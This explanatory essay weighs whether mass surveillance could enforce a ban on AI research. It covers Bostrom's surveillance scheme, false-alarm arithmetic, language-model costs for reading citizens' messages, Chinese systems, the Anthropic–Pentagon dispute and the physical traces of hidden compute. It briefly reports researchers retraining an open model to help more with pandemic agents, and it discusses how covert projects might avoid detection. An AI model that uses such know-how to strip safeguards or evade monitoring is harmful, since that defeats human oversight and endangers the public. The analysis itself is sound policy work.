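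The law might also do some good before enforcement was reliable. Like Scher, Benson-Tilsen expects a ban to deter people partly through stigma, and he adds that researchers generally want to publish, so even a ban they could evade would slow the work. He compares it with laws against computer crime, which presumably stop some students from hacking into their school's grades, though piracy is still widespread. AI research seems closer to hacking grades, since it usually takes years of work, a salary and colleagues, while piracy takes one person a few minutes. But nobody has measured the deterrent effect, and it would be weakest on people who thought the ban was wrong or could work for a foreign government.

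## The case for enforcement by general surveillance, and the case against it

No criminal law deters everyone. States put up with this for murder and fraud because each offence does limited harm, and the police can often catch the offender afterwards. The case for watching the whole population concerns technologies so destructive that catching the offender afterwards would be too late.

The best-known version of the argument for general surveillance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs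 need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he regards it as luck that these are very hard to produce.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve the worst problems between states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up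 more than one person in a million, which would be more than 70 people in a country of 70 million.

He finds several milder remedies inadequate as general solutions. Censorship fails because other people can rediscover the secret. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already widely available, and punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of such people needed to cause a disaster is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and could be as low as one. The state would therefore have to stop people while they were still preparing, and almost never fail.

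### How reliable the policing would have to be

Suppose that *N* groups could each cause a disaster, and that each has an independent probability *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 10,000 groups and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, this is about 63 per cent, although each group is very unlikely to cause a disaster. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster from the same 10,000 groups if the police stop a given share of the attempts.

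| Attempts stopped | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance of disaster in a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Practically 100% |
| 90% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

Policing that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would be a remarkable achievement, and on these numbers it would still probably fail within a lifetime.

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many people can end it. The chance of disaster reaches 50 per cent after about 0.7/(*N* × *p*) years. As a rough guide to *N*, he counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. He had no data for *p*, so he tried different values. With a million capable people and a *p* of one in a billion, the median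 survival time is about 700 years. He did not know whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could reduce *p* to zero, though he added that better defences would reduce *N*.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are independent. They might instead all rely on the same method. If there is an even chance that the method fails for all of them, and *p* is twice as high when it works, each group is as dangerous on average as before. But the yearly chance of disaster falls from 63 to about 43 per cent. That is still far too high to accept, so the assumption affects the numbers more than the conclusion. The value of *p* matters much more, and it is largely guesswork.

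Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want a global catastrophe for its own sake, and that those who do tend to be less competent and less well connected. Others, she says, use violence to get something else, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. She adds that terrible things already seem fairly easy to do, yet keep not happening. On the other side, Bostrom cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Their record supports both writers to some extent, since the groups had the motive but never managed to cause destruction on the scale Bostrom fears.

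### Bostrom's surveillance scheme

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind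 readers of the other ways a government might use such a system.

Encryption would not protect a secret programmer, because the cameras would see whatever she typed and whatever appeared on her screen.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. A country of 70 million would pay just under $10 billion a year. He expects the system would save money overall at that price, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. But $140 is only a price at which the scheme would be affordable, and he does not estimate what the devices, computing and staff would cost. Much of the cost would depend on how many officers were needed to back up the software.

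He also mentions smaller versions. The state might tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", or send anonymised footage to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities if at least 10 of them voted to investigate.

Many readers have taken this argument as a recommendation. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell on a talk Bostrom gave about the paper, quotes his reply that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said he was describing what a general ability to survive black balls would require. In an on-stage conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, he conceded that surveillance had "huge downsides". In the paper he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers no overall verdict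 on surveillance, and suggests that in practice it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better whistleblower systems and closer tracking of key equipment.

These caveats are real, but Bostrom's point about timing weakens them. A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, and a surveillance system takes years to build. He therefore suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with some risk that someone would use the system to impose totalitarian rule. A reader who thinks the hypothesis even moderately probable could conclude that construction should start soon.

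### When the argument applies to AI

The argument for watching everyone applies to AI only if small groups can build dangerous systems. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take risks with everyone's safety. He sees no clear way for domestic surveillance to help with that problem and thinks surveillance could even make it worse. As long as a leading model needs a huge data centre, *N* is small, and inspectors can visit the few companies and governments involved without monitoring anyone else. *N* would rise if better methods brought dangerous work within reach of a few people with ordinary hardware, but how small such a project could become is disputed.

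Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main danger of superintelligence is that it would give people raw power and make other dangerous technologies easier to create. On this view, a state would need to count everyone with access to a sufficiently capable model, whether or not they do research. In *Which Future?* (2026), he cites work led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available language model to give far more help with pandemic agents. A law restricting AI research might prevent the next such model, but it would do nothing about copies that people already have.

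Even if small groups could build dangerous AI, they need not want to destroy anything, unlike the people in Bostrom's examples. Someone may carry on with restricted research because she thinks the danger is exaggerated. Far more than one person in a million probably thinks so, which raises *p*. But most of these people have careers and families and do not want to go to prison, so ordinary penalties should deter them much better than they would deter a doomsday cult.

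Bostrom's argument supports the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone (he says more than 99 per cent of the population) strongly condemns. Those acts clearly include destroying a city, but they do not currently include finding a cheaper way to train a language model. A government that used general surveillance to enforce a research ban would be going well beyond what his argument justifies.

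A state acting alone would also bear the full burden of surveillance for only part of the benefit. If half of the 10,000 groups lived abroad, a state that stopped every group at home would still face a 39 per cent chance of disaster each year. Bostrom accepts this and says some technologies would require both near-perfect policing and a world authority able to impose it everywhere.

### Chilled speech and conformity

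Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Jon Penney, a legal scholar, set out the main objection in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026). People who know they are being watched censor what they say and do, and become more conformist and easier to control. The effect is stronger when the surveillance is personal, when the watcher has authority, and when people are unsure what might get them into trouble. Schneier and Penney describe a Chinese man, Lao Duan, who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras at a major intersection recognised him, and a large billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

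They worry most about the long-term effect on social progress. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once both illegal and seen as immoral, then came to be seen as moral while still illegal, and were later legalized. This happened only because some people broke the rules and, over decades, showed everyone else that the rules could change. Perfect enforcement would have stopped those people at the start. Bostrom's condition that the police suppress only what nearly everyone condemns might not have protected them, because very large majorities once condemned same-sex relationships.

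Brewer reaches a similar conclusion from the most favourable case she can construct, an effective, democratically approved worldwide system run by good people. Drawing on the legal scholar Neil Richards, she argues that new ideas often form best away from public view, so even this system would limit free thought and discourage eccentricity. Bostrom concedes much of this, writing that people who felt permanently on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

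The size of the effect is harder to establish. Schneier and Penney give no measurements, and they say the technology is too new to have any real precedent. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes some evidence on the other side. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most of the citizens who interested it, yet he is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals. Unlike Apple, however, officials enforcing a research law could arrest people. The boundary of the offence would also be vague, and Schneier and Penney expect that kind of uncertainty to make the chilling effect worse. A student might avoid perfectly legal work on training methods because she could not tell whether the software would flag it.

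### Capture and permanent tyranny

Brewer then drops the assumption that good people are in charge. Once a state has paid for the system, using it against lesser crimes costs little, and a semi-authoritarian leader could turn it on peaceful protesters. People who wanted to do great harm would have a reason to seek jobs in the surveillance administration. AI would give them another reason, because an agency that could see every researcher's screen would have access to the best methods in the country, including the ones it had banned.

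Elections, courts, strikes and revolts have removed many bad governments, and all depend on people being able to organise against those in power. A system that reliably intercepts small groups preparing a catastrophe could also intercept small groups preparing a revolt. The same formula applies to both. If 10,000 groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of bringing down a dictatorship, the dictatorship will probably fall within a year. If the police stop 99.99 per cent of the attempts, the dictatorship has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century. Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

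Surveillance would therefore replace one small yearly risk with another. If a surveillance system had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of coming under the control of someone who could never be removed, the chance over a century would be about 39 per cent. That might be worth accepting if the alternative were near-certain destruction, but not if the original danger were much smaller. Both probabilities are unknown. Nielsen calls Bostrom's scheme an extreme solution that people should consider only if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is close. He later argued that vulnerability is a matter of degree and depends partly on a society's institutions. On that view, it looks more reasonable to consider partial measures than to choose between doom and total surveillance.

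In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok (2022) argues that a global surveillance state might increase the risk of catastrophe, while rapid and broad technological progress could reduce it. A commenter objected that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a particular kind of black ball, such as a disease that one malicious person could use to kill billions.

Bostrom responds to the fear of tyranny by arguing that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. This argument has some force. Nielsen thinks societies are already sliding into surveillance in response to crises, often under systems designed by the police or other powerful bodies. But the argument works only if the safeguards survive a crisis, when the system's owners will be under the greatest pressure to loosen them.

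### Screening that reveals only violations

The usual compromise is to let software examine everything and show people only the violations. Bostrom calls a version of this "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each official would see only the information she legitimately needed. Nielsen proposed "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for liberty as well as safety, and argued that surveillance could be much improved because most existing systems have little outside oversight.

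Such methods already work for some narrow tasks. Brewer gives the example of police who want to know which phones were near several related crime scenes. They used to collect every number that had connected to the nearby masts. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford developed a way to compare the masts' lists of numbers while they are encrypted, so that the police learn only which numbers appear on all of them. Nielsen mentions a similar approach that would let companies that make DNA to order check an encrypted order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of it.

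Restricted AI research is much harder to screen for. Software can check whether a phone number appears on all the lists, or whether a DNA order matches known sequences. But the most important violation of a research law would be a training method nobody had seen before, so the software would have to infer what a piece of code was for. Encryption could guarantee that the software had applied its criteria and revealed only the result, but not that the criteria were sensible.

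Somebody would have to write the surveillance criteria, and there would be good reasons to keep them secret. People could use a precise list of forbidden methods to decide what to try, and a precise description of the warning signs to avoid detection. But secrecy would also prevent citizens from knowing whether the criteria had been extended to cover, for example, trade union meetings. Requiring several bodies to approve each change would help if they were independent, but much less if the same leader appointed all of them.

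Auditing the software would also intrude on privacy. To find out how many violations it misses, auditors have to examine people it did not flag, whose privacy the system is meant to protect. They could take a small random sample, but if violations are very rare, the sample will probably contain none. Planting test cases would show only whether the software detects tricks the auditors have thought of. Bostrom's citizen juries could restrain officials who wanted to spy on their opponents, but they would be poor judges of code. If each of the 100 jurors had an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking ordinary programming for restricted research, the jury would send about 55 per cent of innocent cases to the authorities.

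Nielsen has become more cautious about whether anyone can solve these problems. He wrote in 2026 that it is not possible "with current understanding" to build humane values into the design of surveillance so that nobody has to trust the people in charge, though he still sees many promising ideas. For now, automated screening is easier to defend inside declared organisations, where the company knows that inspectors are reading its code and can challenge a finding in court. But screening only those organisations would miss a few people working at home on their own computers, who are the reason general surveillance might be necessary.

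## Whether pattern recognition removes the labour limit on surveillance

Whether a scheme like Bostrom's is practical depends largely on how much of the work software can take over from people.

*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier, 2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom she talked to and what she bought. One hired to spy plants a bug and reports what the target said. Computers took over most surveillance years ago, because phones, payment cards and apps record people's movements and purchases anyway. Spying still took a lot of labour, because someone had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Schneier predicted that language models would change this, because they can summarise an hour's meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic.

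Enforcing a ban on AI research would take a lot of spying. Location records might show that two machine-learning researchers met every Thursday, but not whether they were discussing a new training method or playing chess.

### What it used to cost to follow people

East Germany's Stasi shows how many people it once took to spy on a population. According to the historian Jens Gieseke, it had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, in a country of a little over 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. About 189,000 unofficial informants also reported to it. Some of the staff were guards and passport officers who weren't watching anyone, but even at this size the Stasi could listen to only a fraction of the population. At the same ratio, a country of 300 million would need almost 1.7 million full-time staff.

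*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what American federal agents would spend to track one suspect's movements by different methods, assuming an agent's time costs $50 an hour.

| Method | Agents' time | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit in five cars | Five agents throughout | $184,800 | $275 |
| Covert pursuit on foot | Five agents throughout | $168,000 | $250 |
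| Radio beeper, followed by one car | Two agents throughout | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | Four hours in total | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the phone company | None in the field | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

The beeper cut the cost by only about 60 per cent, because two agents still had to follow the signal by car. GPS made tracking about 770 times cheaper than using the five cars, because nobody had to follow the target once the device was installed.

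Bankston and Soltani were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that police had carried out a search by attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracking it for 28 days. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". To restore that protection, Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb, that courts treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less.

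Their figures exclude the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. The figures therefore show that machines had removed most of the labour from collecting location data by 2014, but not that machines could work out what a suspect was doing.

### From a recording to an arrest

To catch someone through their conversations, a state would have to collect the conversations, transcribe them, link the transcripts to a person, summarise them, rank them against everyone else's, and act on the results. Machines can now do much of the work at every step except the last.

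Data collection is automatic wherever a sensor or log already exists, and impossible where there is neither. If the records are stored, officials can also use them to look into the past. For example, if they discovered a forbidden project in its third year, they could look up whom its members had met in the first.

Face recognition has become much more accurate. In 2018 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best programs searched for faces among about 12 million people and missed the right one in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014. Those tests used fairly good photographs, and the programs will do worse with images from a street camera at night. Transcription software similarly works well on clear speech but less well when several people talk over each other in a noisy room.

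Records that share a phone number or a bank card are easy to link, but linking accounts used to be much harder when the only clue was what somebody had written under a false name. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match such accounts. The models extracted clues about a writer's identity, searched for people with similar profiles, and then compared the best candidates in detail. The researchers tested this on accounts whose owners they already knew, for example by matching users of the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn pages. In the best case, the method found 68 per cent of the matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy.

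This would help a regulator identify the author of a forbidden method posted anonymously. But people who link their own accounts, as some of the test subjects had, may be easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. One wrong answer in ten is also far too many to justify an arrest, though it is acceptable for a tip.

Schneier thought the summarising step would transform spying. He admitted that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but people do too, and a good analyst can't be copied a million times. He also described searches that no human team could do across a whole country. For instance, software could uncover an organisation by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then for everyone those people pass the instructions on to. A covert AI project with a director and a few team leaders might well have that pattern. The ranking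 step matters because harmless groups, such as restaurant kitchens and amateur orchestras, would have it too.

Software needs a description of an offence, or examples of it, to rank people by suspicion. Banks can train their systems on years of confirmed frauds. A state that had just banned AI research would have no record of past violations, so it would have to rely on a written description or invented examples.

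People still have to follow up what the software finds. It can draft a warrant application, but in a country with working courts an officer has to swear to it and a judge has to read it. Investigators then have to go to the site, search the computers and question the suspect.

### Reading ten million people's words

Suppose that ten million people each produce 15,000 words a day in speech and messages, or 150 billion words altogether. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words a day. The state would need 1.25 million full-time readers to read everything, or one for every eight people monitored.

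AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 150 billion words is about 200 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read everything for $20,000 a day.

Actual prices lead to a similar result. When OpenAI released its GPT-5 models in August 2025, it charged 5 cents per million tokens of input for the smallest, GPT-5 nano, and $1.25 for the full model. At those prices the reading would cost $10,000 a day with nano or $250,000 with the full model. Writing a 100-token note on each person would add $400 or $10,000 a day. The full model would therefore cost about $95 million a year, or less than $10 for each person watched. Human readers paid $100 a day would cost $125 million every day. Companies have usually cut the price of a given level of ability over time, so these 2025 prices are more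 likely to be too high than too low.

Speech costs more to process than text. At 150 words a minute, 15,000 words take 100 minutes to say. OpenAI's cheaper transcription service cost about 0.3 cents a minute in 2025, or 30 cents per person per day and $3 million a day for all ten million people. That is about $110 per person per year, excluding microphones, which is not far below the $140 that Bostrom considered affordable for his whole scheme. A government running its own software on its own chips would presumably pay less.

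The cost of labour no longer limits how much a rich state can read. It could afford to have software read every word its citizens said or wrote, if it could get hold of the words. What it could do with the results would depend on how often the software was wrong.

### How false alarms bring the labour back

In a hypothetical country of 300 million, 500 people are doing restricted research. The software catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent people. Both figures are assumptions, and very generous ones for such a vague offence.

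The software correctly flags 495 violators, but it also flags about 300,000 innocent people, or 0.1 per cent of 300 million. Only about one flag in 600 is correct.

Now suppose the state screens only 50,000 specialists with the skills to do the work, and that all 500 violators are among them. The same software again flags 495 violators, but now only about 50 innocent people, so about 91 per cent of its flags are correct. This percentage is higher than before because violators make up a much larger share of the people screened.

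These figures are for a single screening, but a surveillance system would normally run all the time. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people each day, and each day's errors were independent, an innocent person would have a 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent, chance of getting through a year without being flagged.

| Who the state screens | How often | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are violators |
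|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million residents | Once | 495 | About 300,000 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 specialists | Once | 495 | About 50 | 91% |
| 300 million residents | Daily for a year | 500 | About 92 million | Practically 0% |
| 50,000 specialists | Daily for a year | 500 | About 15,000 | 3% |

The daily rows are probably too pessimistic, because errors tend to repeat. A teacher who writes about neural networks might be flagged every morning, and investigators could clear her once and then ignore later flags. But people change what they work on, and a permanent clearance would let a specialist take up secret research later without being investigated.

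If an investigator needs a 40-hour week to check each flag, the single screening of specialists would occupy about 12 investigators for a year. A single screening of the whole population would occupy about 6,700, which is a large but possible agency. If the whole population produced 300,000 new flags every day, the state would need about 2.4 million investigators, well above the number of full-time staff it would have if it employed as many per resident as the Stasi did.

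More software could do some of the checking. Suppose a second program reviewed everyone flagged in one pass, clearing 99 per cent of the 300,000 innocent people and keeping 99 per cent of the real violators. That would leave about 3,000 innocent people and 490 violators, few enough for investigators to check, and 14 per cent of the flags would be right. This works only if the second program makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models trained on similar text will probably flag many of the same innocent people.

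A state that wants to police research should therefore start with a list of people who could plausibly do the work. It could compile one from published papers, university records and company payrolls without listening to anybody's conversations. Scher and colleagues estimate that between a few thousand and tens of thousands of people are close to frontier AI, so the 50,000 in the example is about right.

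But a list of only 50,000 specialists also makes the software less necessary. If an interview took one official a full day, fewer than 250 interviewers could see everyone on the list every year. Pattern recognition is therefore most accurate on a group that the state could have policed through interviews. It mainly adds the ability to search everyone else, and nearly all of its flags there would be wrong. If 100 of the 500 violators were self-taught outsiders who had never published, neither the interviews nor the screening of specialists would find them.

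### What China's systems have achieved

The best statistical evidence that automated recognition strengthens a state's control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

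To test whether the technology worked, these economists used the weather, since people are more likely to protest in some conditions than in others. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a simple comparison between cities, because officials cannot choose the weather. But places that bought the cameras may also have changed their policing in other ways. The finding also may not apply to AI research, because programmers can work at home, while protesters have to appear in public, where cameras can record their faces.

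Police in Xinjiang, where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out people for investigation. It combined data from checkpoints, phones and official files. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked bulletin about one week in June 2017, when the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

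The officials could deal with two-thirds of the list so quickly because they did not have to show that anyone had committed a crime. A government willing to punish innocent people can skip most of the checking, so a false alarm rate that would overwhelm an ordinary prosecutor's office hardly slows it down. It still needs police to round people up and guards to hold them.

More recent reports concern language models. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of journeys by Uyghurs and others the authorities considered high-risk. The request is good evidence that some official or contractor wanted such a system, but rather weak evidence that anybody built it. It also suggests that the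 user thought software could link separate records, which earlier analysts had to do by hand.

### Data the state cannot read

Automated reading does not help a government that cannot obtain the text. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so tapping the network gives software no readable text to summarise. Officials can still see who contacted whom, and can read messages on a phone that they have seized or hacked. Schneier mentions the Israeli company NSO Group, which helps governments break into phones. Seizing or hacking phones suits a list of suspects better than a whole population.

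Research is also hard to monitor because much of the evidence is never communicated to anyone. Code and test results may stay on one person's computer. Inspectors can demand to see them at a declared organisation, but elsewhere the state would need a warrant for a particular machine, or something like Bostrom's cameras pointing at every screen.

The law on automated analysis is also unsettled, at least in America. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that courts have yet to decide whether police centres that use AI to analyse video are conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It also argues that the Supreme Court's recent decisions on long-term digital tracking suggest they are. If courts agreed, the police would normally need a warrant. To get one, they would need a reason to suspect a particular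 person, which they don't have when they begin general screening.

American agencies can avoid some of these limits by buying data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* explains that the government can buy information people have shared with private companies, such as the location they give a weather app or their browsing history, with only a procurement contract and no warrant or court order. Foreign intelligence surveillance under a law known as Section 702 has statutory limits and a special court to oversee it, but the commercial data market operates outside that system. In March 2026 the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) sent a letter calling on Congress to stop federal agencies from using this "data broker loophole" to evade limits on mass surveillance.

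An agency enforcing a research ban could use the same market to find out who regularly visited a known laboratory or read many papers on training methods. In the past, few agencies had the staff to go through such data for millions of people, but language models make this work much easier.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Purchased data was reportedly one of the issues in a 2026 dispute over whether an AI company could stop its government from using its models for mass surveillance. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

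American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

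The company argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The department replied that a supplier should have no say in military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

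If the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance, promising not to should have been easy. It may have refused partly because the two sides meant different things by the term. Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a *New York Times* report that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Buying such data is currently legal, so "all lawful uses" would have covered it. Anthropic could have seen using a model to analyse the data as the kind of surveillance that the law had failed to anticipate. The department also had a more general objection. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits.

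On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

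Two courts have since reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process, but noted that the department could choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

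Lin's ruling remained in effect after the Washington decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both lawsuits concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither is likely to settle whether agencies may use AI to analyse the data they buy.

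The dispute suggests that suppliers are a weak check on surveillance. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the department's prompts, enforce the limits technically, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A government can also run an openly published model on its own computers, with no supplier to object. A refusal by the company with the best model might still delay a surveillance programme or make it less accurate, and Anthropic's refusal at least made the government's terms public.

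### How a regulator could find out

Nobody has published a good test of whether software can pick out restricted AI research from ordinary work. A regulator could run one with volunteers. Several thousand programmers and researchers would agree to let software screen their messages and code for six months, and a few dozen of them would secretly work on harmless projects that imitated restricted research. The people running the software would not know which volunteers were doing this. A second team would look for the same projects using only interviews and tips.

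The most useful result would be the number of hours investigators spent per project found. If the team with the software needed far fewer hours than the interviewers and missed no more projects, pattern recognition would have relaxed the labour limit for the group that matters most. A long trial would also show whether the software kept wrongly flagging the same people, whom investigators could clear once, or flagged new people every week.

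Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the software could screen a whole country. If it flagged none of 3,000 innocent volunteers, the regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.1 per cent. In a population of 300 million, that still allows up to 300,000 false alarms per screening. To establish a rate below one in a million by the same method, the regulator would need three million volunteers.

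## What physical traces a hidden AI project would leave

A regulator can search for the machines used in restricted research instead of the people doing it. A group that trains large models has to buy thousands of chips, then house, power and cool them, and somebody has to pay for it all. Each of these leaves an observable trace.

Larger projects leave stronger traces. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, use about 20 kilowatts with their servers, roughly as much as 20 American homes. A thousand use a little over a megawatt, about as much as a hospital, and cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. A hundred thousand use more than 100 megawatts and cost about $3 billion.

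A project could do a lot of forbidden work well before reaching that last size. At half their peak speed, a thousand H100s would exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run in 12 days, and 100,000 would exceed it in under three hours.

### Chips, power, heat, buildings and money

Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out. A regulator can therefore start with the makers' sales records. Most buyers are also easy to find. Five American companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

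A domestic regulator can demand sales records and visit buyers, but foreign observers mostly have to rely on customs data, court cases and company registers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Tracing individual shipments is much slower than comparing trade totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips over three years, together worth about $13.4 million, or less than half of one per cent of the Malaysian gap. Sales records cannot show where a chip went after a resale or what anyone used it for.

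Large amounts of electricity are harder to buy unnoticed, because the grid operator has to make sure it can supply a new customer. A regulator can ask the utility for the customer's name and meter readings, while a foreign observer may see only the substation. But a meter shows how much a customer uses but not what the electricity is for, and a bitcoin mine or aluminium smelter can use as much as a data centre. A site with its own power plant might not appear in the grid's records, although in America its gas turbines would need an air-quality permit.

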